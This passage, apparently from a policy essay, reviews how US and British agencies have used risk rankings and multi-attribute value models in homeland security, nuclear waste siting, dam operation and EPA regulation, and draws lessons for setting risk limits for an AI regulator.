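Domestic surveillance is a harder test because people disagree about both its value and its effects. In *Differentiating Conflicts in Beliefs Versus Value Tradeoffs*, Dillon, Lester and colleagues (2012) built a multi-attribute model for six ways of gathering intelligence within the United States. Two groups of students and a group of police officers weighted the attributes and scored each option on them.

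The groups gave different weights, as one would expect, but they also gave different scores. People who supported an option scored it higher on every attribute than people who found it unacceptable. Dillon and colleagues call this a halo effect, meaning that a general liking for something affects how people judge its separate qualities.

This could easily mislead an AI regulator. At the first panel's rates, one extra level of monitoring is as bad as 1,000 deaths. Suppose two people accept that rate, but one expects the monitoring to save 2,000 lives and the other expects 500. The first will support the monitoring and the second will oppose it. Someone who knew only their conclusions might think the second person cares more about privacy.

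People who rate a programme as more effective also tend to rate it as less intrusive. This is suspicious, since a programme's effectiveness often comes from collecting more information. The halo doesn't prove bias, because someone who honestly thinks a programme is effective, cheap and unintrusive has good reason to support it. But it is another reason for a regulator to have its assessors estimate the effects and to ask the public only how to weight them.

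Friedman (2014), in research partly funded by the department, attributed Americans' different reactions to risk more to their values than to their knowledge of the facts. These values included judgments about the status of the victims and the proper role of government, and the pattern held regardless of party or education. If that is right, better risk estimates will settle fewer disputes about surveillance than officials might hope.

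### The department's own risk models

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) examined six of the department's many risk models and methods. It found that the models for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes were near the state of the art, but that none of the others was yet adequate for supporting decisions, because nobody had tested whether they were valid and reliable.

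Many of the models multiplied three numbers: the threat (the chance of an attack), the vulnerability (the chance that it succeeds) and the consequences. That works for floods, but attackers can respond to defences by choosing a different target. Suppose two railway stations each face a 5% chance of an attack that would kill 100 people. Multiplication suggests that making one station impregnable would save five lives on average, but it would save none if the attackers switched to the other station.

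The committee also found numbers that were far too precise. One method rated the security of a group of sites at 52.48 before improvements and 68.78 after them, and its developers called this "a 31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability". If each figure were off by 20%, the sites could have been less secure after the improvements than before. The committee couldn't tell whether the 31% referred to deaths, dollars or something else. The health department declined to rely on a model of bioterrorism risk, partly because it received only a document and couldn't change the assumptions to see how the results changed.

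The National Research Council advised the Department of Homeland Security to compare terrorism and natural disasters side by side on several measures rather than combine them into one indicator of risk. Its main reason was that it thought nobody could estimate the probability or social effects of terrorist attacks well enough. That is a problem with the estimates that go into a value model, and better weights wouldn't solve it. The advice is therefore a weaker argument against a severity index than it seems. With good estimates, analysts would have no obvious reason to value a death from a flood and a death from a bomb on different scales.

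The committee was more hopeful about comparing precautions that help with several dangers. Extra hospital capacity, for example, is useful in both a natural epidemic and a biological attack. An AI regulator could likewise start with precautions that are worthwhile whether or not an attack involves AI.

The department's estimates of consequences mostly covered deaths, physical damage and immediate economic losses, and sometimes injuries. They left out fear, social disruption and other effects, which gave those effects a weight of zero. The National Research Council warned that in a terrorist attack the omitted effects could matter more than the ones the models included.

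### Deliberative risk ranking

Researchers at RAND tested a way to compare different dangers without a formula. The method, called deliberative risk ranking, gives people the same facts about each danger and asks them to put the dangers in order. It was first developed for environmental and health risks. Russell Lundberg applied it to homeland security in his RAND doctoral dissertation, *Comparing Homeland Security Risks Using a Deliberative Risk Ranking Methodology* (2013).

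In autumn 2012, 26 members of the public each attended one of three workshops, which lasted five or six hours. They read four-page summaries of ten dangers. The summaries described each danger using 17 attributes, such as average deaths a year, economic damage and disruption of government services. The attributes came from a review of earlier research (Lundberg, 2018, *A multi-attribute approach to assess homeland security risk*).

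Participants first ranked the dangers individually. They then ranked the attributes in order of concern, and the organisers used these answers to calculate a second ranking of the dangers. After considering why the two rankings differed, participants discussed the dangers and agreed on a group ranking. Finally, each person ranked the dangers again and was free to disagree with the group.

Pandemic flu, hurricanes and earthquakes ranked highest, and anthrax attacks and cyberattacks lowest. Agreement among participants rose during the day in all three workshops, although in one the increase could have been due to chance. A terrorist nuclear explosion ranked first in one group, third in another and sixth in the last, because people disagreed about how likely it was. Participants also approved of the department using their rankings, rating the idea 4.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 6.

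Participants were most concerned about the greatest number of deaths in a single event, the average number of deaths a year, and serious injuries. Using both measures of deaths gives extra weight to large disasters, because deaths in a large disaster also raise the yearly average. People who are especially averse to catastrophes may want this, but others might count the same deaths twice without noticing.

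*Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) compared the workshop rankings with a nationally representative survey in which people made quicker, more intuitive judgments. It found evidence that the deliberative method gets people to think more carefully, as intended. This supports giving a panel time and information, though careful thought does not guarantee a correct ranking. The workshops also involved 26 paid volunteers from two cities, so differences from the survey could partly reflect who took part.

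The department has used a version of the method. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* describes how its officials reached a consensus on which cross-border dangers stood out. The list included terrorism, drugs, illegal immigration, diseases and invasive species, which differ from one another about as much as the harms from AI do.

However, a ranking can't set a risk limit. It could place AI-assisted biological attacks above cyberattacks without showing whether a 1% chance of a biological attack is acceptable. The workshops also asked people to rank attributes by concern, not by how much a specified change mattered, so their answers don't show how large an economic loss people would consider as bad as one death. Like the ranking of drugs by harm, a ranking of dangers also leaves out what people would have to give up to reduce them.

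### RAND's National Risk Characterization

In 2016 the department asked RAND for a repeatable way to describe the main dangers to the country. Willis, Tighe and colleagues (2018), in *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization*, chose 28 threats and hazards, from nuclear attacks and human trafficking to droughts and counterfeit goods. They described the consequences of each on the same set of attributes:

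| Kind of harm | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Health, safety and security | Deaths; injuries and illnesses; loss of confidence in health, safety or security |
| Economic | Damage in dollars; disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Environmental | Greatest damage in a single episode |
| Governance | Greatest disruption of the nation's essential functions in a single episode |

Two figures measure deaths, the average number per year and the highest number in a single episode. The governance attribute is rated low, medium or high, depending on how many people a disruption affects and how long it lasts.

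This measure of governance has little to do with civil liberties. A government that secretly read everyone's messages while keeping every public office open would cause no disruption by this measure. The Dutch national assessment is broader because it scores damage to the democratic rule of law. The RAND assessment also describes the effects of threats and hazards but not of the policies meant to prevent them, so it wouldn't capture liberties lost to those policies.

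Willis and colleagues used the parts of the deliberative method that define and describe dangers, and left judgments about priorities to later stages of planning. They did not combine the attributes into one score. RAND slides on using the work to set priorities include an elicited ranking as one step. The public can't check the results, because the completed summaries are in a companion volume that RAND does not make generally available.

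Keeping the attributes separate avoids hiding a value judgment in a formula, but officials still have to weigh them, and outsiders cannot see how they do so.

### From models to spending

The department's preparedness grants are the clearest case of official weights affecting how money is distributed. In 2008 the department's Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) awarded more than $7 billion in over 6,000 grants. Five programmes that used some form of risk analysis accounted for more than half of its grant money. In most of its grant formulas, FEMA gave threat 20% of the weight and consequences 80%, and it treated every applicant as equally vulnerable because it lacked the staff to assess them all.

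FEMA's weights balance how likely an attack is (threat) against how bad it would be (consequences), rather than one kind of harm against another. If FEMA added the two scores, a city with no threat could still get 80% of the maximum. For some programmes it cut the weight on threat to 10%, so that the results would depend less on uncertain assumptions about terrorists. The National Research Council found that FEMA seemed to have chosen the weights "in an ad hoc fashion", without outside technical review. Since population dominated the score for consequences, the formula roughly allocated money by population. Congress also guaranteed every state a minimum amount under one programme.

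Another programme sorted about 6,400 chemical plants into four risk tiers, based almost entirely on how many casualties an attack could cause. It did not yet consider economic losses, so a plant whose destruction would halt an industry but hurt nobody could rank below one where an attack might kill a few people.

The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey came closer to using a value model. It runs airports, bridges and tunnels, and it helped the department develop a tool called TRAM for comparing threats to them. Experts score the damage an attack would do on several factors, such as casualties and economic impact, from 0 to 10. The tool multiplies each score by a rating of the factor's importance, from 1 to 5, and adds up the results. Experiments have found that direct ratings of importance like these are the least sensitive to ranges.

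The Port Authority used the tool to decide how to protect one of its sites from a bomb. A computer simulation showed that the damage could be worse than the agency's engineers had expected. Analysts then estimated how much different combinations of reinforcement and security would reduce the risk, and the agency's leaders chose one "within its risk tolerance and budget constraints". The review treats the tolerance and budget as given and does not explain how the Port Authority set them.

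Proposals to protect airliners from shoulder-fired missiles show more clearly how value tradeoffs could affect spending. In 2005 RAND estimated that equipping the US fleet with defenses would cost about $11 billion, plus $2.1 billion a year to operate them, or $32 billion over ten years. It also estimated that a week-long shutdown of air travel after an attack could cost the economy more than $15 billion.

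Suppose an attack killed 300 people and caused a $15 billion loss. At $14.2 million per death, the total harm would be about $19 billion, and even a perfect defence would have to prevent 1.7 such attacks in ten years to be worthwhile. At the first panel's $100 million per death, the harm would be $45 billion, and a 71% chance of one attack would be enough to justify the defence. If experts had put the chance of an attack at around 80%, the value assigned to a life could have decided whether the defence was worthwhile.

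Detlof von Winterfeldt and Terrence O'Sullivan analysed the same problem with a decision tree in 2006. The National Research Council cited their study as a possible example of a case where the attack was specific enough for probabilities to be useful. US airlines never had to install the systems across their fleets, but this doesn't show that either analysis determined the policy. RAND's recommendation to wait also rested on doubts about cost and reliability, which would have been good reasons to wait whatever value officials put on a life.

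John Mueller and Mark Stewart applied break-even reasoning to the whole security budget in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011). They calculated that the extra $75 billion a year the United States was spending on homeland security would be worthwhile only if, without it, the country would suffer 1,667 successful attacks a year, or more than four a day, like the one attempted in Times Square in 2010. They assumed that each attack would cost about $100 million and that the extra spending would prevent 45% of the losses.

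Their conclusion is hard to dispute for small attacks. Even if people considered the harm from each one ten times as bad, the spending would be worthwhile only if the country would otherwise face about one every two days. The conclusion is less secure for attacks on the scale of September 11. At $200 billion per attack, the spending would be worthwhile if one would otherwise occur at least every 14 months, or every 12 years with the tenfold multiplier. With that multiplier, someone who expected such an attack once a decade would support the spending, but someone who expected one once a century would not. Adding a cost for lost privacy would make the spending harder to justify in every case.

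This record contains no evidence that a government set a risk tolerance or a security budget by eliciting people's tradeoffs. Keeney's figures were illustrative, the surveys measured opinions, and the value model was a proposal. FEMA's weights affected grants, but they are not known to have been derived from anyone's considered values. Officials used deliberative ranking only to decide which dangers stood out. Some evidence may be secret, although Willis and colleagues report that a government audit criticised the department for not using risk information when it implemented its 2010 strategy review.

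Elicited weights have therefore never had a proper trial in homeland security, so the record there is little evidence that they fail. It also gives an AI regulator no successful example to cite. The regulator could start with one recurring decision, such as how long to test a model before release, and publish the weights and the limit they imply before it knows which model the limit will affect.

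## The record in environmental regulation

Environmental agencies have tested elicited weights more seriously than security agencies have. In several cases, analysts scored the options an agency was about to choose between and published the results, so outsiders could see whether the agency's decision matched the scores.

### Five sites for nuclear waste

In 1982 Congress told the US Department of Energy to find a place to bury the country's most radioactive waste. The department had to nominate at least five sites and recommend three of them for detailed study. *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites* (Merkhofer and Keeney, 1987) put the cost of that study at up to $1 billion per site. In 1984 the department ranked the sites with three simple formulas. After many complaints about the formulas, it brought in decision analysts to apply multi-attribute utility theory.

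The analysis (U.S. Department of Energy, 1986) used 14 attributes for the roughly 80 years before the repository would close and two for the 100,000 years afterwards. The 14 covered deaths among workers and the public; damage to scenery, wildlife and historical sites; disruption of nearby communities; and the costs of building the repository and transporting waste to it.

Technical specialists estimated each site's effects, and four senior managers in the department supplied the value tradeoffs. The managers gave their tradeoffs before seeing the estimates, so they could not adjust them to help a favourite site. They treated a death among the public as equivalent to $4 million (about $12 million in today's money) and a worker's death as equivalent to $1 million. The table shows the results for the period before closure, with environmental and social damage converted to dollars at the managers'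 rates.

| Site | Deaths | Environmental and social damage | Costs | Total, including deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, Nevada | 40 | $71 million | $8.9 billion | $9.1 billion |
| Richton Dome, Mississippi | 39 | $139 million | $10.0 billion | $10.2 billion |
| Deaf Smith County, Texas | 43 | $119 million | $10.6 billion | $10.8 billion |
| Davis Canyon, Utah | 44 | $220 million | $11.6 billion | $11.9 billion |
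| Hanford, Washington | 72 | $23 million | $14.4 billion | $14.5 billion |

Costs determined the ranking of the sites. They differed by more than $5 billion between the cheapest site and the most expensive, while all other factors combined differed by at most $158 million.

Safety after closure hardly affected the ranking, because the specialists expected every site to contain the waste extremely well. Even at Hanford, the worst of the five, they expected releases over 10,000 years to reach only 0.2% of the legal limit. Under the assumption used to set that limit, those releases would cause between one and two deaths over the whole period. The order of the sites stayed the same unless safety after closure received more than 99% of the weight. The analysts calculated that a weight that high meant accepting more than 350 cancer deaths before closure to prevent one afterwards.

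The ranking was more sensitive to assumptions about the geology. Under pessimistic assumptions, Yucca Mountain fell out of the top three once people were willing to accept about two early deaths to prevent one later death.

### Why the department chose the site that ranked last

In May 1986 the energy secretary recommended Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith County and Hanford, and the president approved them. Hanford was chosen over Richton Dome, although Hanford ranked last and Richton Dome ranked second. The department had preferred the same three sites in 1984, before it had the new analysis, according to *WA, NV, TX Selected for 1st HLW Repository* (1986) in the trade newsletter ExchangeMonitor.

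In the U.S. Department of Energy's *Recommendation by the Secretary of Energy of Candidate Sites for Site Characterization* (1986), the secretary supported the choice of Hanford mainly by arguing that costs should count for little, because the estimates were preliminary and the department's siting guidelines put costs among the least important considerations. Hanford ranked first when costs were excluded. It was also the only site in basalt, and the law favoured studying different kinds of rock.

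The guidelines ranked considerations by importance without specifying how much each one varied, which is the mistake swing weighting is meant to prevent. Someone can care less about money than about scenery and still think the $4.4 billion cost difference between Hanford and Richton Dome matters more than a modest difference in scenery. By leaving costs out, the secretary gave that cost difference no weight.

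Hanford's lead without costs also depended on how the managers valued workers' deaths. The site had the least environmental and social damage but by far the most expected deaths, mostly among workers and largely from mining accidents. If the managers had valued a worker's death at $4 million, the same as anyone else's, Hanford would have ranked fourth even without costs. This judgment made no difference to the full ranking, because costs outweighed it, but it determined Hanford's place once the secretary set costs aside.

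The argument about rock types is better. The department would build only one repository, so the second and third sites were partly insurance in case the first proved unsuitable. Three sites in similar rock might all fail for the same reason. The analysis had scored sites one at a time, so it couldn't measure the value of a mix of rock types.

Keeney (1987), in *An Analysis of the Portfolio of Sites to Characterize*, later compared sets of sites and found another set of three that was better than the department's by the equivalent of $100 million to $400 million. That difference is far smaller than Hanford's extra cost, presumably because the department would pay the extra cost only if it built there. Studying the sites one after another instead of all at once would have saved much more, the equivalent of $1.7 billion to $2 billion. The department had therefore spent its effort on ranking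 sites, although deciding how many to study at a time mattered more.

Other reviewers also rated the analysis above the decision. Gregory and Lichtenstein (1987), in *A Review of the High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository Siting Analysis*, disputed some of the tradeoffs, the probabilities and two of the scales. They still called the analysis "well done", but found the logic of the recommendation "weak and unconvincing". A board of the National Research Council had praised the method before the decision. But it had twice advised the department to bring in independent experts, and it warned that taking both the estimates and the values from insiders could raise concerns about bias.

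That warning proved right. The Washington State Nuclear Waste Board (1987), a party to the dispute, reported that congressional subcommittees had accused the department of distorting and disregarding its own analysis to justify selecting Hanford. The state went to court, and its voters overwhelmingly backed a referendum telling officials to keep fighting. Opponents' best evidence was the published ranking, which put Hanford last.

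In December 1987 Congress ordered the department to stop work within 90 days at every site except Yucca Mountain (U.S. Code, *Selection of Yucca Mountain site*, 2018). Yucca Mountain had ranked first, but this is weak evidence that the analysis persuaded Congress, because Texas and Washington had powerful members in the House leadership and Nevada did not. Nevada fought the project for decades, the Obama administration moved to abandon it in 2010, and the United States still has no permanent repository for spent fuel from power stations.

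### Britain's committee on the same problem

Britain's plans for its radioactive waste stalled in 1997, when the government refused permission for an underground laboratory near the Sellafield nuclear site. In 2003 the government set up the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management and asked for recommendations that would protect people and the environment and inspire public confidence. The committee had to decide what to do with the waste, such as store it at the surface or bury it, and left the choice of site for later.

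Specialists scored the options, and the committee set swing weights after consulting the public, people who lived near nuclear sites and other interested groups. The committee also discussed ethical questions, such as what people today owe to later generations, and made a separate overall judgment to compare with the scores. Deep burial ranked above long-term storage.

In 2006 the committee recommended deep burial, with secure storage until a repository was ready, and proposed that communities should volunteer to host it. The government accepted the main recommendations within months. Morton, Airoldi and Phillips (2009), in *Nuclear risk management on stage*, describe the recommendations as "remarkably well-received". They worked on the committee's analysis, so they are not neutral, but the government's quick acceptance supports their description.

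Two of the committee's members, David Ball and Keith Baverstock, left in 2005 after complaining that it made too little use of scientific expertise. In *Strategic appraisal of environmental risks*, Dietz and Morton (2011) compared the committee's work with the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change. They concluded that the committee would have handled uncertainty better by using explicit probabilities, as the review did, and that the review would have handled ethics better by involving the public more.

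The American study was weaker on public involvement but stronger on uncertainty, because its analysts had assigned probabilities to events such as a fault moving through the repository. The difference in how people reacted cannot be credited to public involvement alone, because the American decision named three places and the British one named none. When Britain later looked for a place, Cumbria's county council withdrew from the search in 2013, although two district councils there wanted to continue. People who agree on a general policy may still refuse to bear its burdens themselves.

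### The Yavapai and the Orme Dam

The Yavapai residents of the Fort McDowell reservation in Arizona rejected the scoring itself. The federal Bureau of Reclamation had long wanted to build the Orme Dam near Phoenix to control floods and store water. The reservoir would have covered more than half of the reservation and forced the residents to move. In 1976 they voted by more than two to one against selling the land.

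The sociologist Wendy Espeland recounts the dispute in a 1998 book. Many of the bureau's older engineers were committed to the dam. A newer group of planners wanted to compare alternatives systematically, and built a study in which they scored each plan on effects such as flood control, water supply, cost and social disruption. They asked people from different interest groups how much these effects mattered to them.

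The Yavapai took part in the public debate but would not accept a procedure in which enough flood control could make up for the loss of their land. They regarded the land as part of who they were, and many compared selling it to selling their mother. For them, even a very high score for social disruption would have misrepresented the loss.

In 1981 the interior secretary, James Watt, backed a different plan, which relied on other dams and left the reservation alone. Espeland's account suggests that both the refusal and the study contributed to the decision. The Yavapai's protests, including a march to Phoenix, made the dam politically harder to support. The study led the bureau to seriously consider alternatives its engineers had neglected, and these turned out to offer most of what the Orme Dam would have provided.

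The case therefore supports setting some limits before weighing anything, but it is an easy test because the government had a good alternative and could respect the refusal without giving up much. If the only other choice had been frequent floods in Phoenix, the refusal might have failed. A regulator that meets such a refusal should look for new options before it asks how strong the refusal is.

### Operating dams with stakeholders' weights

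Stakeholders have been more willing to give weights when the question was how to operate an existing dam. Glen Canyon Dam in Arizona controls the flow of the Colorado River through the Grand Canyon. Changing the flow during the day to match electricity demand makes the power more valuable, but it erodes beaches and can harm native fish. The US Interior Department needed a 20-year plan for operating the dam.

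Michael Runge and co-authors described the supporting analysis in a 2015 report for the US Geological Survey. Scientists predicted the effects of several ways of operating the dam, and representatives of the agencies and groups involved gave swing weights. The analysts could then show how each alternative performed under each representative's weights, without having to average them.

The department wrote a new alternative that combined good features of two others, and adopted it in December 2016 instead of simply picking the highest-scoring one. A comparison that shows why each option does badly for somebody can help people design a better one, which may be more useful than the ranking.

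Some values were hard to fit into the analysis here as well. Managers had removed and killed trout near the mouth of the Little Colorado River to protect the humpback chub, a native fish. The Zuni, for whom the area is sacred, objected to the killing, so managers planned to remove trout alive where they could. As in the Yavapai case, changing the options helped more than finding the right weight for the value at stake.

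British Columbia's public power company, BC Hydro, used similar methods to rewrite the operating rules for most of its dams, starting in the late 1990s. For each river, a committee of company staff, government officials, First Nations and local residents agreed on objectives such as power revenue, fish habitat, flood control and recreation. Analysts modelled different patterns of water release and showed the committee a table of the results. Members dropped alternatives that did worse on every objective, asked for new ones, and repeated the process several times.

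When only a few alternatives remained, many committees compared each member's direct ranking of them with the ranking implied by that member's swing weights. A member whose two rankings disagreed had a reason to reconsider one of them. The committees reached consensus on nearly all of the company's 23 plans.

That is an impressive rate for groups that included a power company and people who fished the rivers it had dammed. But consensus meant that everyone could accept a plan, which is easier than agreeing that it is the best one. The members also did not have to agree on weights, because someone who cared mainly about salmon and someone who cared mainly about power could support the same plan.

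The province also made agreement easier. It compensated BC Hydro for lost power revenue by lowering its water charges, so the company had less to lose from a plan that favoured fish. It excluded the damage caused by building the dams, which mattered greatly to many First Nations, so the committees settled a narrower dispute than the one some members most wanted to resolve.

*Multiattribute utility analysis as a framework for public participation* describes a comparable American case, in which stakeholders used this method to choose a site for a hazardous waste facility. Technical criteria had already narrowed the options from 156 to five. Few of the participants had relevant technical training, but they could take part because the analysts separated judgments about what would happen at each site from judgments about how serious it would be. The 1986 nuclear study had also separated these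 two kinds of judgment, but only insiders made them.

### Pollution and chemicals

Decisions about where to put waste and how to operate dams concern particular places. Setting general rules for an industry is harder for a regulator, and the record there is much more limited.

Staff at an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) office in Philadelphia developed a method called Multi-Criteria Integrated Resource Assessment, or MIRA. Stahl, Cimorelli and Chow (2002) describe its nine steps in *A New Approach to Environmental Decision Analysis*. Stakeholders choose the criteria and the options, analysts gather data, and everyone then discusses how to place the data on a common scale. Stahl and colleagues explain that a figure means little until people say how good or bad it is in the decision at hand. For example, $100 is expensive for a pencil but cheap for a car. Participants next weight the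 criteria with the analytic hierarchy process, look at the resulting ranking, and repeat the exercise with different scales and weights.

MIRA, like deliberative risk ranking, is meant to help people learn. Stahl and colleagues say they avoided multi-attribute utility theory because they did not want a single best answer. That is a weak reason, since an analyst can rerun an additive model with as many sets of weights as people like. Discussing scales in MIRA may at least reduce the analytic hierarchy process's usual problem with ranges, if participants keep the scales in mind when they set the weights.

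They illustrated MIRA with EPA's 1995 approval of a fuel additive. An exercise done seven years after the decision can show that the method is workable, but not that officials would act on the result.

Chemical regulation offers a closer parallel to AI, because some programmes require manufacturers to look for safer substitutes. *Use of multi-criteria decision analysis in regulatory alternatives analysis* (2013) examined how such a programme might judge manufacturers' choices, using lead solder and its lead-free substitutes as a test case. The researchers asked stakeholders to weight criteria including health, technical feasibility and economic feasibility. They then ranked the alternatives using both multi-attribute utility analysis and outranking, and varied the data rules and weights to see what changed.

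This design would be useful to an AI regulator that lets companies assess their own models. If each company chooses its own criteria, weights and method, it can search for the combination that favours the product it already wants to sell. A regulator could prevent this by fixing all three in advance and requiring companies to report whether a second method gives a different answer. The solder study was a demonstration, though, and was not done to inform a pending regulatory decision.

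*Multicriteria Decision Analysis* (Linkov, Satterstrom and colleagues, 2006) reviewed how American and European agencies made decisions about contaminated land and sediment. The US agencies relied mostly on physical models and engineering tools, and often handled stakeholders' preferences case by case, if at all. Several programmes were beginning to consider formal methods. One obstacle was that careful elicitation is expensive, and cheap surveys may not capture what people really prefer. Linkov and colleagues tested their own proposal on a hypothetical case.

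### Laws that forbid weighing costs

The law sometimes bars an agency from using these methods. The US Clean Air Act requires EPA to set national limits for common air pollutants at the level "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. Industry groups challenged EPA's 1997 limits for ozone and fine particles, arguing that the agency should have considered the cost of meeting them. About 40 economists, including Kenneth Arrow, supported this argument.

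In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Congress had told EPA to consider costs in other parts of the Act but not in this one, and the Court would not assume that it had hidden such an important power in vague language. States can consider costs later, when they decide which factories, vehicles or power stations must cut their pollution.

The ruling works well if pollution is harmless below some level. Scientists have not found such a level for ozone or fine particles, so any limit above zero probably allows some deaths. Justice Stephen Breyer pointed out in a separate opinion that the Act does not require EPA to remove every health risk, however small. The agency therefore has to decide how many deaths are tolerable, but it is not allowed to justify that decision by the cost of preventing them. Critics suspect that officials consider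 costs anyway without saying so.

There is a respectable argument for the bar on considering costs. Much of the information about costs comes from the companies that would have to pay them, which gives those companies an incentive to exaggerate. A health limit set without considering costs doesn't depend on their forecasts. The bar also forces officials to say publicly what level of pollution is safe enough before bargaining begins over who should pay. An AI regulator would likewise depend on companies to estimate what a delay would cost.

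The meaning of a single word can determine whether an agency must weigh costs. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, EPA could restrict chemicals that posed an "unreasonable" risk. EPA tried to ban most uses of asbestos, but a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency had not properly compared the ban's costs and benefits with those of milder rules. In 2016 Congress kept the word "unreasonable" but required EPA to decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering costs. EPA may consider costs only when choosing how to respond to the risk. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), by contrast, the Supreme Court held that the agency had to consider costs before deciding whether it was "appropriate" to regulate power stations' emissions of mercury and other toxic pollutants.

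The New York bill against "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk" from AI doesn't define "unreasonable". A company could cite the asbestos case to argue that a risk is unreasonable only if the benefits of AI don't justify it, and its opponents could cite the 2016 law to argue that benefits are irrelevant. If legislators want a regulator to use a break-even probability, which depends on lost benefits, they should say so in the statute.

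### Money values for health gains

Even where the law stops EPA from using costs to set a limit, presidents have required the agency to estimate the costs and benefits of major rules. For decades it estimated the benefit of preventing early deaths by multiplying the number a rule would prevent by the value of a statistical life. A large share of the benefits it claimed have come from reductions in fine particles.

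Changing the value assigned to a life can provoke public anger. In the early 2000s EPA published some estimates that valued the lives of people over 70 at 37% less than those of younger adults, because surveys suggested older people would pay less to reduce their risk. Critics called this a "senior death discount", and in 2003 the agency's head, Christine Todd Whitman, dropped it. Despite the survey evidence, the public would not accept an official statement that older people's lives were worth less. An AI regulator that publishes the weights it used to set a risk limit should expect people to react to what those weights imply about them, as well as to the limit itself.

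EPA went further in January 2026, when it decided to stop putting money values on certain health effects of ozone and fine particles. The agency continues to estimate companies' costs in dollars, and officials can still describe the health effects in words or numbers.

In 2024, EPA tightened its limit on fine particles. It estimated that by 2032 the change would cost about $590 million a year and prevent up to 4,500 early deaths a year, and it valued the health benefits at up to $46 billion. Without that valuation, the dollar figures would show a cost of $590 million a year and no benefit.

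The benefits are uncertain, but leaving them out is a poor way to deal with that. If each life is valued at $14.2 million, as the Department of Transportation does, the rule would be worth its cost by preventing 42 deaths a year. Those 42 deaths are less than 1% of EPA's upper estimate, so the rule would still roughly break even if that estimate were a hundred times too high.

The same imbalance could arise with AI, in either direction. A company can estimate the revenue it would lose from a six-month delay much more precisely than anyone can estimate the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic. A regulator that counted only the figures it trusted would therefore see the delay as pure loss. Almost any delay would look worthwhile, however, if the regulator counted deaths but left out medical benefits as too speculative.

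### When the analysis affected the decision

These cases differ in how ready the decision-maker was to use the results, and in whether the people affected took part more than once.

| Case | Decision-maker ready to use the results | Repeated rounds with people affected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear waste sites | Only in part | No | The secretary chose two of the top three sites and the one that ranked last |
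| British nuclear waste policy | Yes | Yes | The government accepted the main advice, but finding a site proved much harder |
| Orme Dam | Divided | Yes, though the Yavapai rejected the scoring | The secretary backed a plan without the dam |
| Glen Canyon Dam | Yes | Yes | The department adopted a new plan that drew on the analysis |
| British Columbia's dams | Yes | Yes | Committees agreed on nearly all the plans |
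| Fuel additive and solder | No decision was pending | No, as far as is known | No effect on a decision |

The pattern is suggestive, but there are few cases, and the two conditions usually occurred together because an agency willing to listen is also more likely to pay for several rounds of meetings. The analysts who ran the successful exercises wrote many of the accounts of them, and failures may have gone unreported. The successes also tended to involve lower stakes. A committee that chooses the wrong flow for a river can measure the effect on fish and change the flow a few years later.

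All of these analyses compared a known set of options, so they don't show how well the method works when the options don't exist yet. A regulator setting a general limit for future AI models faces that situation. A decision about one finished model is much closer to the successful cases. Assessors could estimate the results of releasing the model now, releasing it to selected users, and holding it for three or six months of further tests, and the regulator could compare them.

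AI does not yet have a public body like the Interior Department or British Columbia's water regulator, with both the power to decide and a reason to ask for weights. Companies decide on most releases themselves and have published nothing to suggest they would follow weights supplied by outsiders. The office that the New York bill would empower might become such a body, since it would have to consult widely and review its rules every year. But the nuclear case shows that a legal duty to compare options is not enough. The energy department commissioned an excellent analysis, and the secretary was still free to set aside the attribute that determined the ranking.

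Repeated rounds are easier for AI in one respect. Companies release new models every few months, so the same panel could assess each in turn, compare its earlier expectations with what happened, and revise its weights. Bringing together the people affected is harder. A river committee can include most of the groups that use the river, and its members know they will have to live with one another afterwards. The people an AI-assisted attack might kill could be anywhere, and few of them have any reason to keep taking part.
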